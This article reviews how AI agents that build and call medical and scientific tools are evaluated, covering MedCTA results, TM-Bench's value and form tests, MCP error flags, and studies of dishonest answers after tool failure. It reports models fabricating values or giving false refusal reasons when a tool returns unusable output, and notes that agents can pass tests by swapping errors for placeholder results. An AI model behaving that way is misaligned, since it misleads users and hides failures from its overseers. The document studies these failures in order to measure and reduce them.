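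Some reference answers may still be wrong. One task is to identify the imaging plane of a neck MRI scan, and the reference answer is coronal, a vertical slice that shows the body from the front. But the tools' output describes a round airway in the middle, which sounds more like a horizontal slice.

### What counts as a valid call

Ashraf and colleagues count a tool call as valid if the tool exists, the arguments fit its schema, and the run produces a non-empty output. This definition checks little beyond the form of the input, so a call that describes the wrong corner of a CT scan still counts as valid. Taken literally, it also rejects some good calls, because `OCR` returns nothing when an image has no text.

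A separate score, argument accuracy, also covers the target. A call gets full credit if every required argument is present and has the right type, and the clinically relevant values match the reference. It gets half credit if it can run and is usable but has harmless extra arguments, small formatting differences, or a box that overlaps the reference region "sufficiently". It gets no credit if the harness can't parse or run it, if it names the wrong file, or if it makes no clinical sense. Neither measure covers input preparation.

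To calculate this score, the harness gives the model the first *n* steps of the reference trajectory and prompts it for step *n* + 1. If the model gives its final answer too early, it gets zero for every remaining step. A low argument score can therefore mean that the model wrote bad arguments, chose the wrong tool, or stopped too early.

### Results for 18 models

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the best argument accuracy, at 13.78%. Ten of the 18 models scored zero. When the models worked through the tasks on their own, GPT-5.4 had the best final-answer score, at 31.54%.

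Ashraf and colleagues also ran three models with the correct next tool supplied at each step, so the models had to write only the arguments and the answer. In another experiment, they gave models the images and questions but no tools. The table shows the scores of five models in per cent. A dash means there is no published result.

| Model | Followed the format | Right tool | Argument accuracy | Final answer | Final answer, correct tools supplied | Final answer, no tools |
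| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.27 | 23.46 | 12.61 | 31.54 | 49.50 | 60.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.78 | 8.80 | 0.59 | 31.32 | 66.40 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.46 | 13.78 | 4.69 | 23.08 | – | 47.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.35 | 17.30 | 0.00 | 25.87 | – | 30.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.20 | 14.37 | 13.78 | 21.64 | 49.50 | – |

Protocol errors, meaning messages or calls that the harness couldn't process, occurred in 64.2% of episodes. In 99.2% of episodes, the model made fewer calls than the reference trajectory contains. Both figures include GPT-4o, which the main ranking leaves out because it helped draft the tasks, so they seem to cover 19 models.

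When a model chose the right tool on its own, its arguments rarely broke the schema. All 118 correct calls to `ImageDescription` and all 32 to `OCR` fitted it, but those tools need only an image. `RegionAttributeDescription` is a better test of choosing a target because it needs a box. The models correctly chose it only ten times across all the runs, and four of those calls had some problem with their arguments. Ten calls are far too few to show how well agents pick a region. The annotators had also cut region steps from the reference trajectories where the steps seemed unnecessary or likely to break, so the benchmark requires fewer boxes than it otherwise would.

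### Poor control or an awkward protocol

Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the models have a good deal of medical knowledge but can't control a sequence of tool calls. They think the models choose the wrong tools, break the protocol and stop too soon. Their main evidence is Claude Opus 4.6's increase from 31.32% to 66.40%.

Another possible explanation is the format MedCTA requires for tool calls. MedCTA prompts the model to write its thoughts, the tool's name and the tool's input as plain text, each after a set marker. Many recent models have been trained in a different method, function calling, in which the model's provider defines a structured format for tool calls. ToolMaker used OpenAI's version. A model could be good at function calling and still fail to produce text that MedCTA's harness can read.

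The scores for following the format suggest a mismatch between how some models write a tool call and how the harness reads it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.35% and GPT-5.4 mini 5.36%, while Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, scored 18.75%. Mistral-7B is unlikely to be better at following instructions in general. The zeros for argument accuracy are also suspicious. Gemini 3 Flash named the right tool in 17.3% of the steps and never earned even half credit for its arguments, although two of the five tools require only an image. A mismatch would explain this better than an inability to name a file.

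One published example has both problems. When asked about the clot in the abdominal CT scan, GPT-5.4 put a free-text interpretation in the arguments of its first call, which made the call fail. The text also wrongly described a chest scan with clots in the arteries of the lungs. GPT-5.4 then answered "pulmonary embolism". A more lenient parser would have accepted the call, but the model had already misread the case.

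Other results fit the paper's explanation better. In a figure comparing ways to detect cancer in lymph nodes, GPT-5.4 could have used `OCR` to read the labels, and no formatting rule prevented it from doing so. It answered without calling any tool, and its answer was incomplete. Among runs without a protocol error, 12.1% ended in a correct answer, against 10.7% of all runs, which implies about 9.9% for runs with an error. (This analysis evidently counts correct answers more strictly than the main ranking, where the average is about 19%.) If the protocol were the only problem, the gap should be larger. The comparison is a weak test, though, because a model that answers without calling any tool also makes no protocol error.

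Supplying the correct tool doesn't clearly distinguish between the explanations either. It somewhat supports the authors' explanation, since the models still had to write the arguments. But it also removes several other tasks at once, including choosing the tool, deciding when to stop and probably some of the formatting.

GPT-5.4 scored higher on these tasks with no tools (60.74%) than with the right tools supplied (49.50%). The model may extract more from an image than `ImageDescription` returns. Its access to the images may also have differed between the two conditions. Ashraf and colleagues write that every agent receives the images, but some of the 18 models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, accept only text and have to rely on the tools for everything in the picture. If the harness treated all the models alike and passed on only a file path, GPT-5.4 had no direct access to the image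 when it ran as an agent.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published runs don't show how much each contributes. Repeating the tasks with the same models and tools, but with each provider's own function calling, would help show this. Until then, the zeros for argument accuracy are poor evidence that these models can't fill in arguments. The evidence that they stop early is stronger, because they do so even in runs without a formatting error. A clinician who reviewed 144 runs by four of the models gave their reasoning an average of 28.5 out of 100, so automatic scoring alone doesn't explain the weak results. Stronger models have come out since, and they may do much better on both counts.

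### Valid inputs that are still poor ones

An input can have the right form, target and preparation and still produce a worse result than the model is capable of. Wang and colleagues studied how much worse in their experiments. They left the trained networks unchanged and had agents write two functions for each tool, one to process the image before it enters the network and one to process the network's output. The prompt required each processed image to keep the format that the tool expects, so the candidate inputs differed in quality but were all acceptable.

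The agent proposed three pairs of functions per round. The system ran each pair on a small set of labelled images and returned a score, which the agent used in the next round. Each run had 20 rounds, and each configuration had 20 runs. The basic agent used GPT-4.1. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used the processing code that the tools' developers had written, in some cases over several years.

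| Tool and task | Measure | Developers' code | Basic agent | Best agent variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polaris, finding single molecules | F1 | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| Cellpose, outlining cells | Average precision | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.417 |
| MedSAM, outlining skin lesions | Overlap plus boundary score (maximum 2) | 0.820 | 0.971 | 1.037 |

The basic agent beat the developers' code on all three tools. One of the agent-written functions is now part of a tool's official code.

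The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. For each configuration, Wang and colleagues pooled the candidates from all runs, picked the 15 with the best scores on the labelled images, and reported the highest score that any of the 15 reached on the test images. Choosing the winner on the test set inflates the result, especially for MedSAM, which has only 25 test images. A fairer measure is how often the top ten candidates from each run beat the developers' code on the test set. Wang and colleagues found that they did so 95.5% of the time for MedSAM and 80.5% for Cellpose, but only 10.5% for Polaris. The gain for Cellpose is reliable but tiny. The agent averaged 0.411 across four different splits of the data, compared with 0.408 for the developers' code.

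The comparison also favored the agent, which could tailor its functions to skin images, whereas MedSAM's developers wrote their code for many kinds of scan. The same advantage probably helped in a later trial on X-rays, where the agent scored 0.880 and the developers' code 0.750. Because the agents changed both the input and output processing, the total gains don't show how much came from better inputs. MedSAM's original output processing was fairly basic, so some of the gain may have come from improving it.

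Polaris gives the clearest example of a value that the tool accepts but that works badly. A setting called `threshold_abs` determines how strong a peak in the network's output must be to count as a molecule. The language model kept suggesting values far from the best range, but they were ordinary numbers of the correct type, and the code ran. When Wang and colleagues corrected this setting alone by hand, the score rose sharply. Showing the agent the developers' functions, which contained better values, raised its score from 0.867 to 0.929.

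Agents don't perform as well in every kind of imaging work. *ReX-MLE* (2025), a benchmark in which agents tackle medical imaging challenges, reports that they lacked the necessary medical and engineering knowledge. The agents that improved Polaris, Cellpose and MedSAM had a narrower task and could score every attempt against 25 to 100 labelled images. An agent that runs MedSAM once on one patient's scan has no such score for checking whether a different contrast setting would have given a better outline.

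## Well-formed outputs and correct outputs

A wrapper can receive a valid input, run without an error and return wrong numbers in the right format. OpenHands, using o3-mini, built such a wrapper for ESM-2. According to the test-by-test results in Wölflein and colleagues' appendix, the tool ran on all three held-out proteins and returned contact maps and sequence representations of the correct types, but failed all six tests of the values in them.

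Catching this fault requires a value test, which is a unit test that compares an output's content with a known correct result. A form test checks only the output's type, dimensions or file format, or whether the file exists.

Form tests are easy to write because the task description already contains everything they need. They also find real faults in code that runs without an error. ToolMaker built one MUSK wrapper with paper summaries and another with o3-mini, and both failed the same form test.

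### Why value tests are harder to write

A benchmark's designers have to run the model correctly themselves before they can write a value test. For UNI, they have to get the weights, prepare the image and extract the vector, which is the same work the agent will be given. If they make a mistake, correct wrappers will fail the test.

Sometimes a model has more than one legitimate output. CONCH's code can return an image's feature vector either before or after a final projection step, depending on the intended use, and TM-Bench's one-sentence task description doesn't specify which. ToolMaker, using o3-mini, built a CONCH wrapper that failed the value test on all three images but passed every other test. The wrapper may have prepared the images incorrectly or returned the other vector.

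Published reference values can have the same problem. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, checks its version of the Epps–Singleton test, a statistical comparison of two samples, against an example from the literature. According to a comment in the code, the values "do not match exactly" because the interquartile range depends on the method for computing quantiles. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, two valid textbook methods give different ranges. One puts the quartiles at 1.5 and 3.5, for a range of 2, and the other puts them at 1.75 and 3.25, for a range of 1.5.

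Hardware adds smaller differences. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that can depend on the chip and the software version, and a network computes many such sums. Two machines that are both working correctly can therefore produce slightly different UNI vectors from the same weights and the same image.

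Random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices, can cause much larger differences. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two correct runs of nnU-Net produce different networks. Fixing the seed helps on one machine but often doesn't reproduce the result on another. MedSSS, a medical language model in TM-Bench, can word the same advice in many ways, so a comparison with one reference text would reject most of them.

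### Choosing a tolerance

The tolerance is the largest difference from the reference that a value test accepts. Suppose a feature extractor returned four numbers instead of 1,024. The table shows an invented reference vector and the outputs of two later runs on the same image.

| Position | Reference | Correct wrapper, different GPU | Wrapper with wrong preprocessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8000 | 0.8004 | 0.7700 |
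| 2 | −1.2000 | −1.1995 | −1.1400 |
| 3 | 0.0500 | 0.0503 | 0.0900 |
| 4 | 2.0000 | 1.9992 | 1.9300 |
| Largest difference | – | 0.0008 | 0.0700 |

A tolerance of 0.01 accepts the correct run and rejects the wrong one. A tolerance of 0.1 accepts both. A tolerance of 0.0001 rejects both, and a developer may then spend a day looking for a bug in the correct wrapper.

A designer can choose a tolerance by running the reference code on several machines and then breaking it on purpose, for example by skipping the colour rescaling or swapping two colour channels. The tolerance should be larger than the differences between machines and smaller than the differences the bugs cause. If the two ranges overlap, no tolerance will work for that image, and the test needs a different image or a different measure.

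A single absolute limit doesn't suit outputs whose sizes vary widely, so many tests combine two limits. For an output *a* and a reference *r*, every position *i* has to satisfy

|*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ| ≤ *α* + *ρ* · |*r*ᵢ|

where *α* is the absolute tolerance and *ρ* the relative one. Relative tolerance alone is risky near zero. With *α* = 0 and *ρ* = 0.001, the limit at position 3 is 0.00005, so the correct wrapper fails there with a difference of 0.0003. It passes at position 4 with a larger difference, 0.0008, because the limit there is 0.002.

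Measures that reduce the whole vector to one number can hide errors. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, is 1 for a perfect match. The wrapper with wrong preprocessing scores about 0.9998 against the reference, so it would pass a threshold of 0.99. Comparing averages is an even weaker test, because a bug that shuffled the reference numbers would leave their average at 0.4125. TM-Bench's value assertions can check a range or a statistical property instead of comparing each number, so its passing results may miss errors like these.

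### TM-Bench's tests by kind

The appendix to Wölflein and colleagues' paper lists the names of all 124 tests, which can be used to sort the tests by kind. The table also shows how many tests of each kind ToolMaker failed in its three configurations.

| Kind of test, judged by name | Tests | Failed with GPT-4o | Failed with GPT-4o and paper summaries | Failed with o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
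| Status: the run ended without an error | 42 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Type or shape of a returned value | 31 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Output file: existence, shape or format | 17 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Count, such as the number of slides processed | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output contains expected keys or text | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 17 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 124 | 8 | 11 | 17 |

Each held-out invocation has one status test. The 17 value tests cover only five of the 15 tools: three tests each for CONCH, UNI and ModernBERT (a language model that fills in a missing word), two for PathFinder and six for ESM-2.

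A test's name only suggests what the test checks. MedSAM's `test_output_file` might compare the mask with a reference mask, or it might only check that the file exists. TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, has a test called `test_types` that might also check that the predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Reading the test code would show what each test checks, and KatherLab keeps the original version in a separate branch of ToolMaker's repository.

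If the names are accurate, value tests catch a disproportionate share of faults. Across the three configurations, ToolMaker failed value tests in 15 of 51 cases (29%) and other kinds of tests in 21 of 321 cases (about 7%). Of those 21 failures, 12 came from nnU-Net, where the run itself ended in an error.

The main configuration shows the same pattern. Three of the five ToolMaker tools with value tests passed, compared with nine of the ten without. The two that returned wrong values, PathFinder and ESM-2, passed every status and form test, so without value tests ToolMaker would have scored 14 out of 15 instead of 12. The sample is small and the tasks differ in difficulty, but some of the nine tools that passed without a value test may well return wrong results.

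### What random output would score

Each tool in TM-Bench could be replaced with a function that runs without an error but returns noise in the right form. Such a function would return random numbers instead of a real feature vector, or save an untrained network instead of a trained one. For Cytopus, the database of gene sets, it would write random genes under the correct cell types, and for ModernBERT it would put a random word in the gap.

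| Likely result, judged by test names | Tools |
| --- | --- |
| Noise passes every test | MUSK, RETFound, STAMP feature extraction, STAMP training, nnU-Net, Cytopus, FlowMap, MedSSS, TabPFN |
| Unclear | MedSAM |
| Noise fails a value test | UNI, CONCH, PathFinder, ESM-2, ModernBERT |

Nine or ten of the noise functions would count as correct tools, and together the functions would pass between 104 and 107 of the 124 tests. ToolMaker with o3-mini built nine correct tools and passed 107 tests. Noise would also pass the nnU-Net task, which ToolMaker failed in every configuration, because a file containing an untrained network is still a model file.

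Nobody has run this experiment, and it doesn't suggest that ToolMaker returned noise. An agent that installs RETFound, loads its weights and gets a vector of the right length has probably done most of the job properly. A small mistake in otherwise correct work, such as missing weights or a skipped preprocessing step, is a more realistic danger. The tests for those nine tools would probably also accept the resulting output.

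Some value tests are missing because results can vary between runs, as when training a STAMP classifier or generating text with MedSSS. But MUSK and RETFound are feature extractors like UNI, so comparing their outputs with a reference vector should work just as well for them.

### Wrong p-values from PathFinder

In the PathFinder task, the tool tests whether a feature of tumour images predicts how long patients live. It receives maps that a trained model has already computed from the slides, a short Python function that turns each patient's map into a risk score, and a table of clinical data. It returns a p-value and a hazard ratio, which measures how the risk of death changes with the score.

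In six of the seven configurations of ToolMaker and OpenHands, the wrapper ran without errors and returned the correct types but gave the wrong p-value on both held-out invocations. In the seventh, OpenHands with o3-mini, the installation failed. No test appears to check the hazard ratio, so it could also have been wrong.

ToolMaker accepted its wrapper each time after one round of corrections. Its prompt tells the judging model to check that the result itself is correct, but defines this as having the right keys and values, with the right types and shapes. The model had no reference p-value for the example data, and any number between 0 and 1 is a possible p-value, so it had little basis for rejecting the one it was given.

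Six failures of the same kind could also mean that the task is ambiguous. The description includes two questions, whether the biomarker is significant and whether it is independent of known biomarkers, but the function returns only one p-value. That value depends on whether the analysis includes the known biomarkers and, if the method divides patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, on the cutoff between them. The repository's code may specify these choices, and finding them is part of the task.

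The published results show only whether each test passed, not whether the six wrappers returned the same p-value. If they did, the description or the reference value would be worth rechecking. If they returned six different values, mistakes by the agents would be the more likely explanation.

### A shape test with nothing to check

The STAMP feature extractor that OpenHands built had the opposite problem. It ended in an error but still passed its three shape tests. The same happened when OpenHands had paper summaries.

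The output folder was presumably empty, so the shape test passed because it had nothing to check, just as Python's `all` function returns `True` for an empty list. Or the tool may have saved usable features under an unexpected name before it crashed, so that the shape test found them but the existence test didn't.

If the folder was empty, the remedy is one extra line that requires at least one file, or better, the expected number of files.

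### Reference outputs

The most direct way to check values is to store a correct output and compare new outputs with it. For example, radiomics is the practice of computing numerical features, such as volume and texture, from medical scans. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) provides standard images for radiomics, including a small artificial one called a digital phantom, and reference values that several research teams agreed on. Pictologics' *Comprehensive IBSI Benchmark Results* reports one radiomics library's results on this benchmark.

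IBSI also specifies how to process each image, which addresses the kind of ambiguity that may have caused the PathFinder failures. For the phantom, Pictologics groups the pixel values into bins of width 1 and doesn't resample the image. For a lung CT, IBSI recommends converting the scan's values to at least 32-bit decimal numbers and then rounding them to whole numbers. Without such instructions, two correct programs could compute different texture values for the same tumour.

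Few domain models have reference values that several teams have agreed on. A grader could instead compare the agent's output with that of a human-written implementation, such as those KatherLab provides in ToolArena. Running both on the same machine would remove most hardware differences and allow a tighter tolerance. But if the human-written version prepares the images wrongly, an agent that prepares them correctly will fail.

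A reference output also checks a tool on only one input. ToolMaker's ESM-2 wrapper matched the references for two ordinary proteins but gave wrong values for the one protein with a masked position.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test needs no correct answer. It changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. Suppose a model predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule. Rotating the molecule should rotate the forces by the same amount. With *x* for the positions of the atoms, *R* for the rotation and *f* for the model, this means

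*f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*)

metatrain, a library for training machine-learning models of atoms and molecules, includes tests of this kind for rotations and reflections, with a tolerance of 0.00001. By default, it skips the form test that counts a model's output features, unless the developer supplies the expected number.

Such a test could catch the MedSAM mistake from the previous section, in which the wrapper enlarges a 512 × 512 slice to 1024 × 1024 but leaves the bounding box unchanged. The tester first runs the tool on the original slice with the box [25, 100, 155, 155]. Then the tester enlarges the slice to 1024 × 1024, doubles the box coordinates to [50, 200, 310, 310], and runs the tool again. A correct wrapper should outline nearly the same organ both times. The faulty wrapper uses the wrong region in the first run but the right one in the second, because the second image needs no resizing.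 The two masks therefore differ, which reveals the bug even if the tester doesn't know where the organ is.

Other relations are even simpler:

- UNI should return the same vector for an image when the tool restarts. A wrapper that forgot the pretrained weights would normally start with new random ones and fail.
- ESM-2's contact map should be symmetric, because if amino acid 10 is close to amino acid 40, then 40 is close to 10. Random numbers would fail this test.
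- FlowMap returns a 4 × 4 matrix for each camera, and part of it has to describe a valid rotation. Random matrices almost never do.
- TabPFN returns both its probabilities and its accuracy. A tester who has the correct labels can recompute the accuracy from the probabilities and see whether the two agree.

These checks would expose the noise functions for several tools that have no value test in TM-Bench. They are less useful against mistakes that affect every run in the same way. For example, a UNI wrapper that skips the colour rescaling returns the same wrong vector after every restart. A PathFinder wrapper that runs the wrong statistical analysis would probably still pass checks that its p-value stays the same when someone reorders the patients or converts survival times from days to weeks. A contact map full of zeros would pass a symmetry check. Metamorphic tests therefore need at least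 one companion test to check that different inputs give different outputs, and preferably one reference output too.

Some relations hold only approximately. Enlarging an image blurs it slightly, so the two MedSAM masks won't match pixel for pixel even when the wrapper is correct. The tester again has to choose a tolerance.

### Agreement with expert labels

Evaluators can also compare an output with an expert's reading of the image. For segmentation, the usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the number of pixels that two masks share, divided by the sum of their pixel counts. If a radiologist marks 1,000 pixels as kidney, MedSAM marks 1,200, and 880 pixels are in both masks, the score is 2 × 880 / (1,000 + 1,200) = 0.80.

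For tools that train a model, labels are often the best option. Two correctly trained nnU-Net models have different weights, but both should outline the prostate reasonably well on scans they haven't seen. A designer could train the reference version several times, record the range of Dice scores and require the agent's model to reach that range. An untrained network would almost certainly fall short. The drawbacks are that each attempt takes a full training run and experts have to label the scans. Experts also disagree about where an organ ends, so the test shouldn't require a perfect score.

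When a tool runs an already trained model, scoring its output against expert labels can give the wrong answer about whether it ran the model correctly. If the 0.80 in the kidney example came from a flawless run of MedSAM and the benchmark required 0.85, every wrapper that ran the model correctly would fail, and a faulty one that happened to shrink the mask might pass. On an easy image, a wrapper with poor preprocessing might still segment a large, bright organ well enough to reach 0.85.

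### Faithful runs and wrong predictions

In the kidney example, comparing the wrapper's output with a reference run can show whether the wrapper ran MedSAM faithfully. Whether MedSAM is right about the patient is a separate question, and answering it requires an expert's label or other evidence about the patient. An agent that builds a wrapper is responsible for running the model faithfully, but a correct wrapper can't make the model more accurate.

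The models themselves make mistakes. *Independent Benchmarking of Prompt-Based Medical Segmentation Models* (2025) tested several kinds of segmentation model, including some based on the same approach as MedSAM, on CT and MRI tasks. They performed strongly overall, but the models that don't work in three dimensions needed a lot of user guidance and tended to mark too much or too little. The three-dimensional models were more consistent across a whole scan but could have trouble detecting the target. A wrapper that reproduced any of these errors exactly would rightly pass a value test based on a reference run.

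ESM-2 predicts a protein's contact map, which may differ from laboratory measurements of the folded protein. An agent's wrapper is correct if it returns ESM-2's prediction exactly, even where the prediction is wrong. Similarly, a correctly calculated p-value from PathFinder describes a biomarker's association with survival in one dataset, but that association may not hold for patients at another hospital.

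## Reporting success and failure truthfully

ToolMaker's faulty PathFinder and ESM-2 wrappers returned wrong numbers with no sign of trouble, so even an agent that reported its results faithfully would have passed them on. Many other failures leave a sign, such as an error message or a missing file. Whether the user learns of these failures depends on whether the program crashed, what status the wrapper returned, and what the agent told the user.

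These signals can disagree. Suppose a user asks for a protein's structure, but ESMFold's weights are missing from the disk. The call could end in at least four ways.

| What happens | Program crashes | Status | Agent's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wrapper doesn't handle the loading error | Yes | Error | "The prediction failed" |
| The wrapper catches the error and returns it | No | Error | "The prediction failed" |
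| The wrapper catches the error and returns a made-up structure | No | Success | "Here is the structure" |
| The wrapper returns the error, and the agent ignores it | No | Error | "Here is the structure" |

The user gets the same false answer in the last two cases, but for different reasons. In the third, the agent repeats what the tool returned, so the wrapper is at fault. In the fourth, the wrapper works correctly and the agent misreports the result.

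### How tools signal failure

In the Model Context Protocol, the `isError` flag that marks a failed run is optional. According to the protocol's *CallToolResult*, which documents the PHP version of the software, a result without the flag counts as successful. A run is therefore reported as successful unless the developer writes code to report a failure.

Under the protocol, a tool error also counts as a successful message, because the server received the request and answered it. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, which covers the TypeScript version, contrasts this with a protocol error, which the language model never sees. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, however, lets clients pass protocol errors to the model, though it describes them as harder for the model to fix.

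The Model Context Protocol used to classify some invalid tool arguments as protocol errors. A proposal from the project moved them all to tool errors, giving the example of a model that requests a flight booking for a past date. If the model receives the error, it can choose another date.

*ToolUniverse Tool Creator*, mims-harvard's guide to writing new tools, requires every tool to return a `status` field of either "success" or "error". The result also contains `data` if the tool succeeded or an error message if it failed. The guide lists raising an exception among the seven most common mistakes, because a tool should catch the exception and return it as an error.

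ToolUniverse's documentation isn't consistent about this format. Its guide to contributing local tools uses a true-or-false field called `success`, so a harness that looks for `status` would find nothing. The sample tool in that guide converts text to capitals and always returns `success` as true. One of its tests sends an empty string and checks that the call succeeds, whereas a sample test in a general guide for contributors checks that the same input fails. Either rule can make sense, since an empty string is harmless to a function that capitalises text but useless to a protein model.

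ToolUniverse's source code also defines seven specific kinds of error, each with suggested next steps and a field showing whether to retry. By default, this field is set to retry when a service is unavailable but not when a dependency is missing. An agent that receives this information can avoid calling a broken ESMFold wrapper ten times.

### An ESMFold wrapper that admits failure

A badly designed wrapper might handle missing weights by returning a placeholder. For example, it could write a PDB file that puts the amino acids in a straight line, 3.8 ångströms apart, the usual distance between neighbours in a chain. The file would have a valid format and open in a structure viewer. A biologist who looked at it would see the problem immediately, but an agent that received only the file's path and a success status would not.

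In the appendix to *Code2MCP*, Ouyang and colleagues print an ESMFold wrapper that returns an error instead. Their system, also called Code2MCP, uses seven language-model agents to turn a code repository into a Model Context Protocol server. It runs the new server's tests, diagnoses any failures and rewrites the code. It converted 32 of 50 scientific repositories, including the one for ESM, where 14 of the 16 generated tools passed.

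If ESMFold's weights fail to load, the wrapper returns `success` as false, no result, and a message that includes the original error. It does the same if PyTorch is missing, if the user requests a GPU that the machine doesn't have, if the protein has more than 1,024 amino acids, or if the network returns no structure. It writes a PDB file only after the network has returned text for it.

The printed code never sets `isError`. Unless another part of the server adds the flag, a failed load is marked as a failure in the wrapper's own field but as a success in the protocol's. A language model that reads the whole result will probably detect the failure, but a harness that counts errors only by `isError` will not count it.

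The wrapper is also too lenient about its input. Before running ESMFold, it deletes every character that isn't one of the 20 standard amino-acid letters. If a negative test included a digit in the sequence, the wrapper would remove the digit and report success, and so fail the test.

The wrapper also corrupts the mask token, `<mask>`, which marks a hidden amino acid. It removes the angle brackets and capitalises the word, leaving MASK, and each of those four letters stands for an amino acid. A protein of 65 amino acids with one hidden would therefore become a protein of 68, with four new amino acids in place of the hidden one, and only the length of the returned sequence would show the error.

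Another tool in the same appendix does use a fallback. It computes Z-transforms, which are sums of infinitely many terms, with the mathematics library SymPy. If computing the infinite sum raises an exception, the tool adds up only the first terms (101 by default) and returns `success` as true, with no note in the result that the sum was cut short.

### What a status test can detect

A status test on a legitimate input runs the tool and checks that the tool reports success. TM-Bench's 42 status tests do this. The table shows how such a test would treat two ESMFold wrappers.

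| Wrapper | Weights load | Weights are missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns an error when loading fails | Passes | Fails |
| Always returns "success" | Passes | Passes |

Both wrappers get the same test result when the weights load, but when the weights are missing, the test fails the wrapper that reports an error and passes the one that returns a placeholder. This is a particular risk when an agent keeps editing its code until the tests pass, because replacing an error with a placeholder turns a failing test into a passing one.

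A negative test is a good start for detecting the second wrapper, and mims-harvard includes one that omits a required argument. But a wrapper can check its arguments and still return a placeholder when its weights are missing. To detect that fault, the tester could run a call that normally works, rename the weights file, then repeat the call and check that it returns an error status. The tester needs both runs because a wrapper that always returned "error" would pass the second run.

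Some tests accept either a success or an error status. The guide's sample test of a live database checks the data if the tool reports success and prints a warning if it reports an error. It does not require the status to be correct. This keeps a temporary outage from failing the test, but a tool whose requests never work would also pass.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

A correct status doesn't guarantee a truthful report. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model tells the user when a tool call is valid but the result is unusable. Its 1,024 questions cover 16 fictional company systems, including banking, flights, sensors and medical results. Each question requires an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The harness forces the model to call the tool and returns the same unusable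 result however often the model retries.

Of the eight kinds of failure, server errors and timeouts have the status "error". The other six have the status "ok", even though the value is redacted, corrupted, outdated, missing or cut off, or the result has the wrong structure.

Each answer gets one of four labels. If a bank balance comes back as "#Zx!!", an honest report says that the service returned an unreadable value. An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as a lack of access to account balances. A hedged answer passes on the value with a warning. A fabrication presents a value without a warning, whether the model invented it or copied "#Zx!!". The main measure is the dishonest rate:

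DR = (*N*F + *N*U) / *N*

Here, *N*F is the number of fabrications, *N*U the number of unfaithful refusals and *N* the number of trials.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers. The judge also saw a description of what each tool could do, so it could check Flash's reasons for refusing. The main analysis covers 688 questions. It excludes the other 336, which fell outside the tool's described purpose, because the judge tended to label refusals on that ground unfaithful even though the reason was true. A human checked ten of these labels and agreed with none.

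The table shows the dishonest rate as a percentage under two system prompts. The neutral prompt has no instruction about tool output, while the deployment prompt instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns.

| Type of failure | Status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redacted value | ok | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted value | ok | 16.3 | 23.3 |
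| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Wrong structure | ok | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Result cut off | ok | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Server error | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| All | – | 10.2 | 14.1 |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that how often the model is dishonest about a tool's failure depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals that failure. Under the deployment prompt, the model was never dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but was dishonest 18.8% of the time, on average, when it returned "ok".

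The two groups differ in more than their status, however. Redacted and corrupted results still have something where the answer should be, while empty and cut-off results don't. The empty and cut-off results led to far fewer dishonest answers, even though they had the same "ok" status. A cleaner experiment would return each bad result twice and change only the status.

The fabrication rate also counts both invented and copied values. An invented balance of $4,182.30 could mislead a user, but a copied "#Zx!!" is obviously not a balance. The high rates for redacted and corrupted values may therefore overstate how often a user would be misled.

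The most practical result is that a short addition to the prompt reduced dishonest answers from 97 of the 688 to 6. The addition requires the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer and explains when to choose `FAILED`. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool's value with one to check it left 31 dishonest answers, and adding a checking instruction without a status line left 45. Sethi and colleagues think the status line works better because it gives the model a recognised alternative to answering.

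None of the nine agent frameworks examined specifies what a model should do after a tool fails. The added lines also helped, though less, when used with the prompts of three of these frameworks. The dishonest rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

The exact rates are uncertain because only one human annotator checked the judge's labels, on just 30 answers. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, and three other models, but no current frontier model. The other three showed a similar pattern across prompts, with higher rates for the smaller ones.

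### When the user wants an answer anyway

A model doesn't always report a tool's failure truthfully, even when the error message is clear. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which the model can see that a tool has failed. The tasks cover five types of failure, with 20 tasks for each: web pages or other sources that the tool can't retrieve, missing attachments, failed code or queries, denied permissions, and outdated data.

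Each family contains four neutral tasks and 16 that put pressure on the model. The user may hint at an expected answer, claim to be in a hurry, force a choice between options or ask the model to conceal the failure.

Zhu and colleagues describe a task as

*s* = (*u*, *o*, *e*, *r*, *h*)

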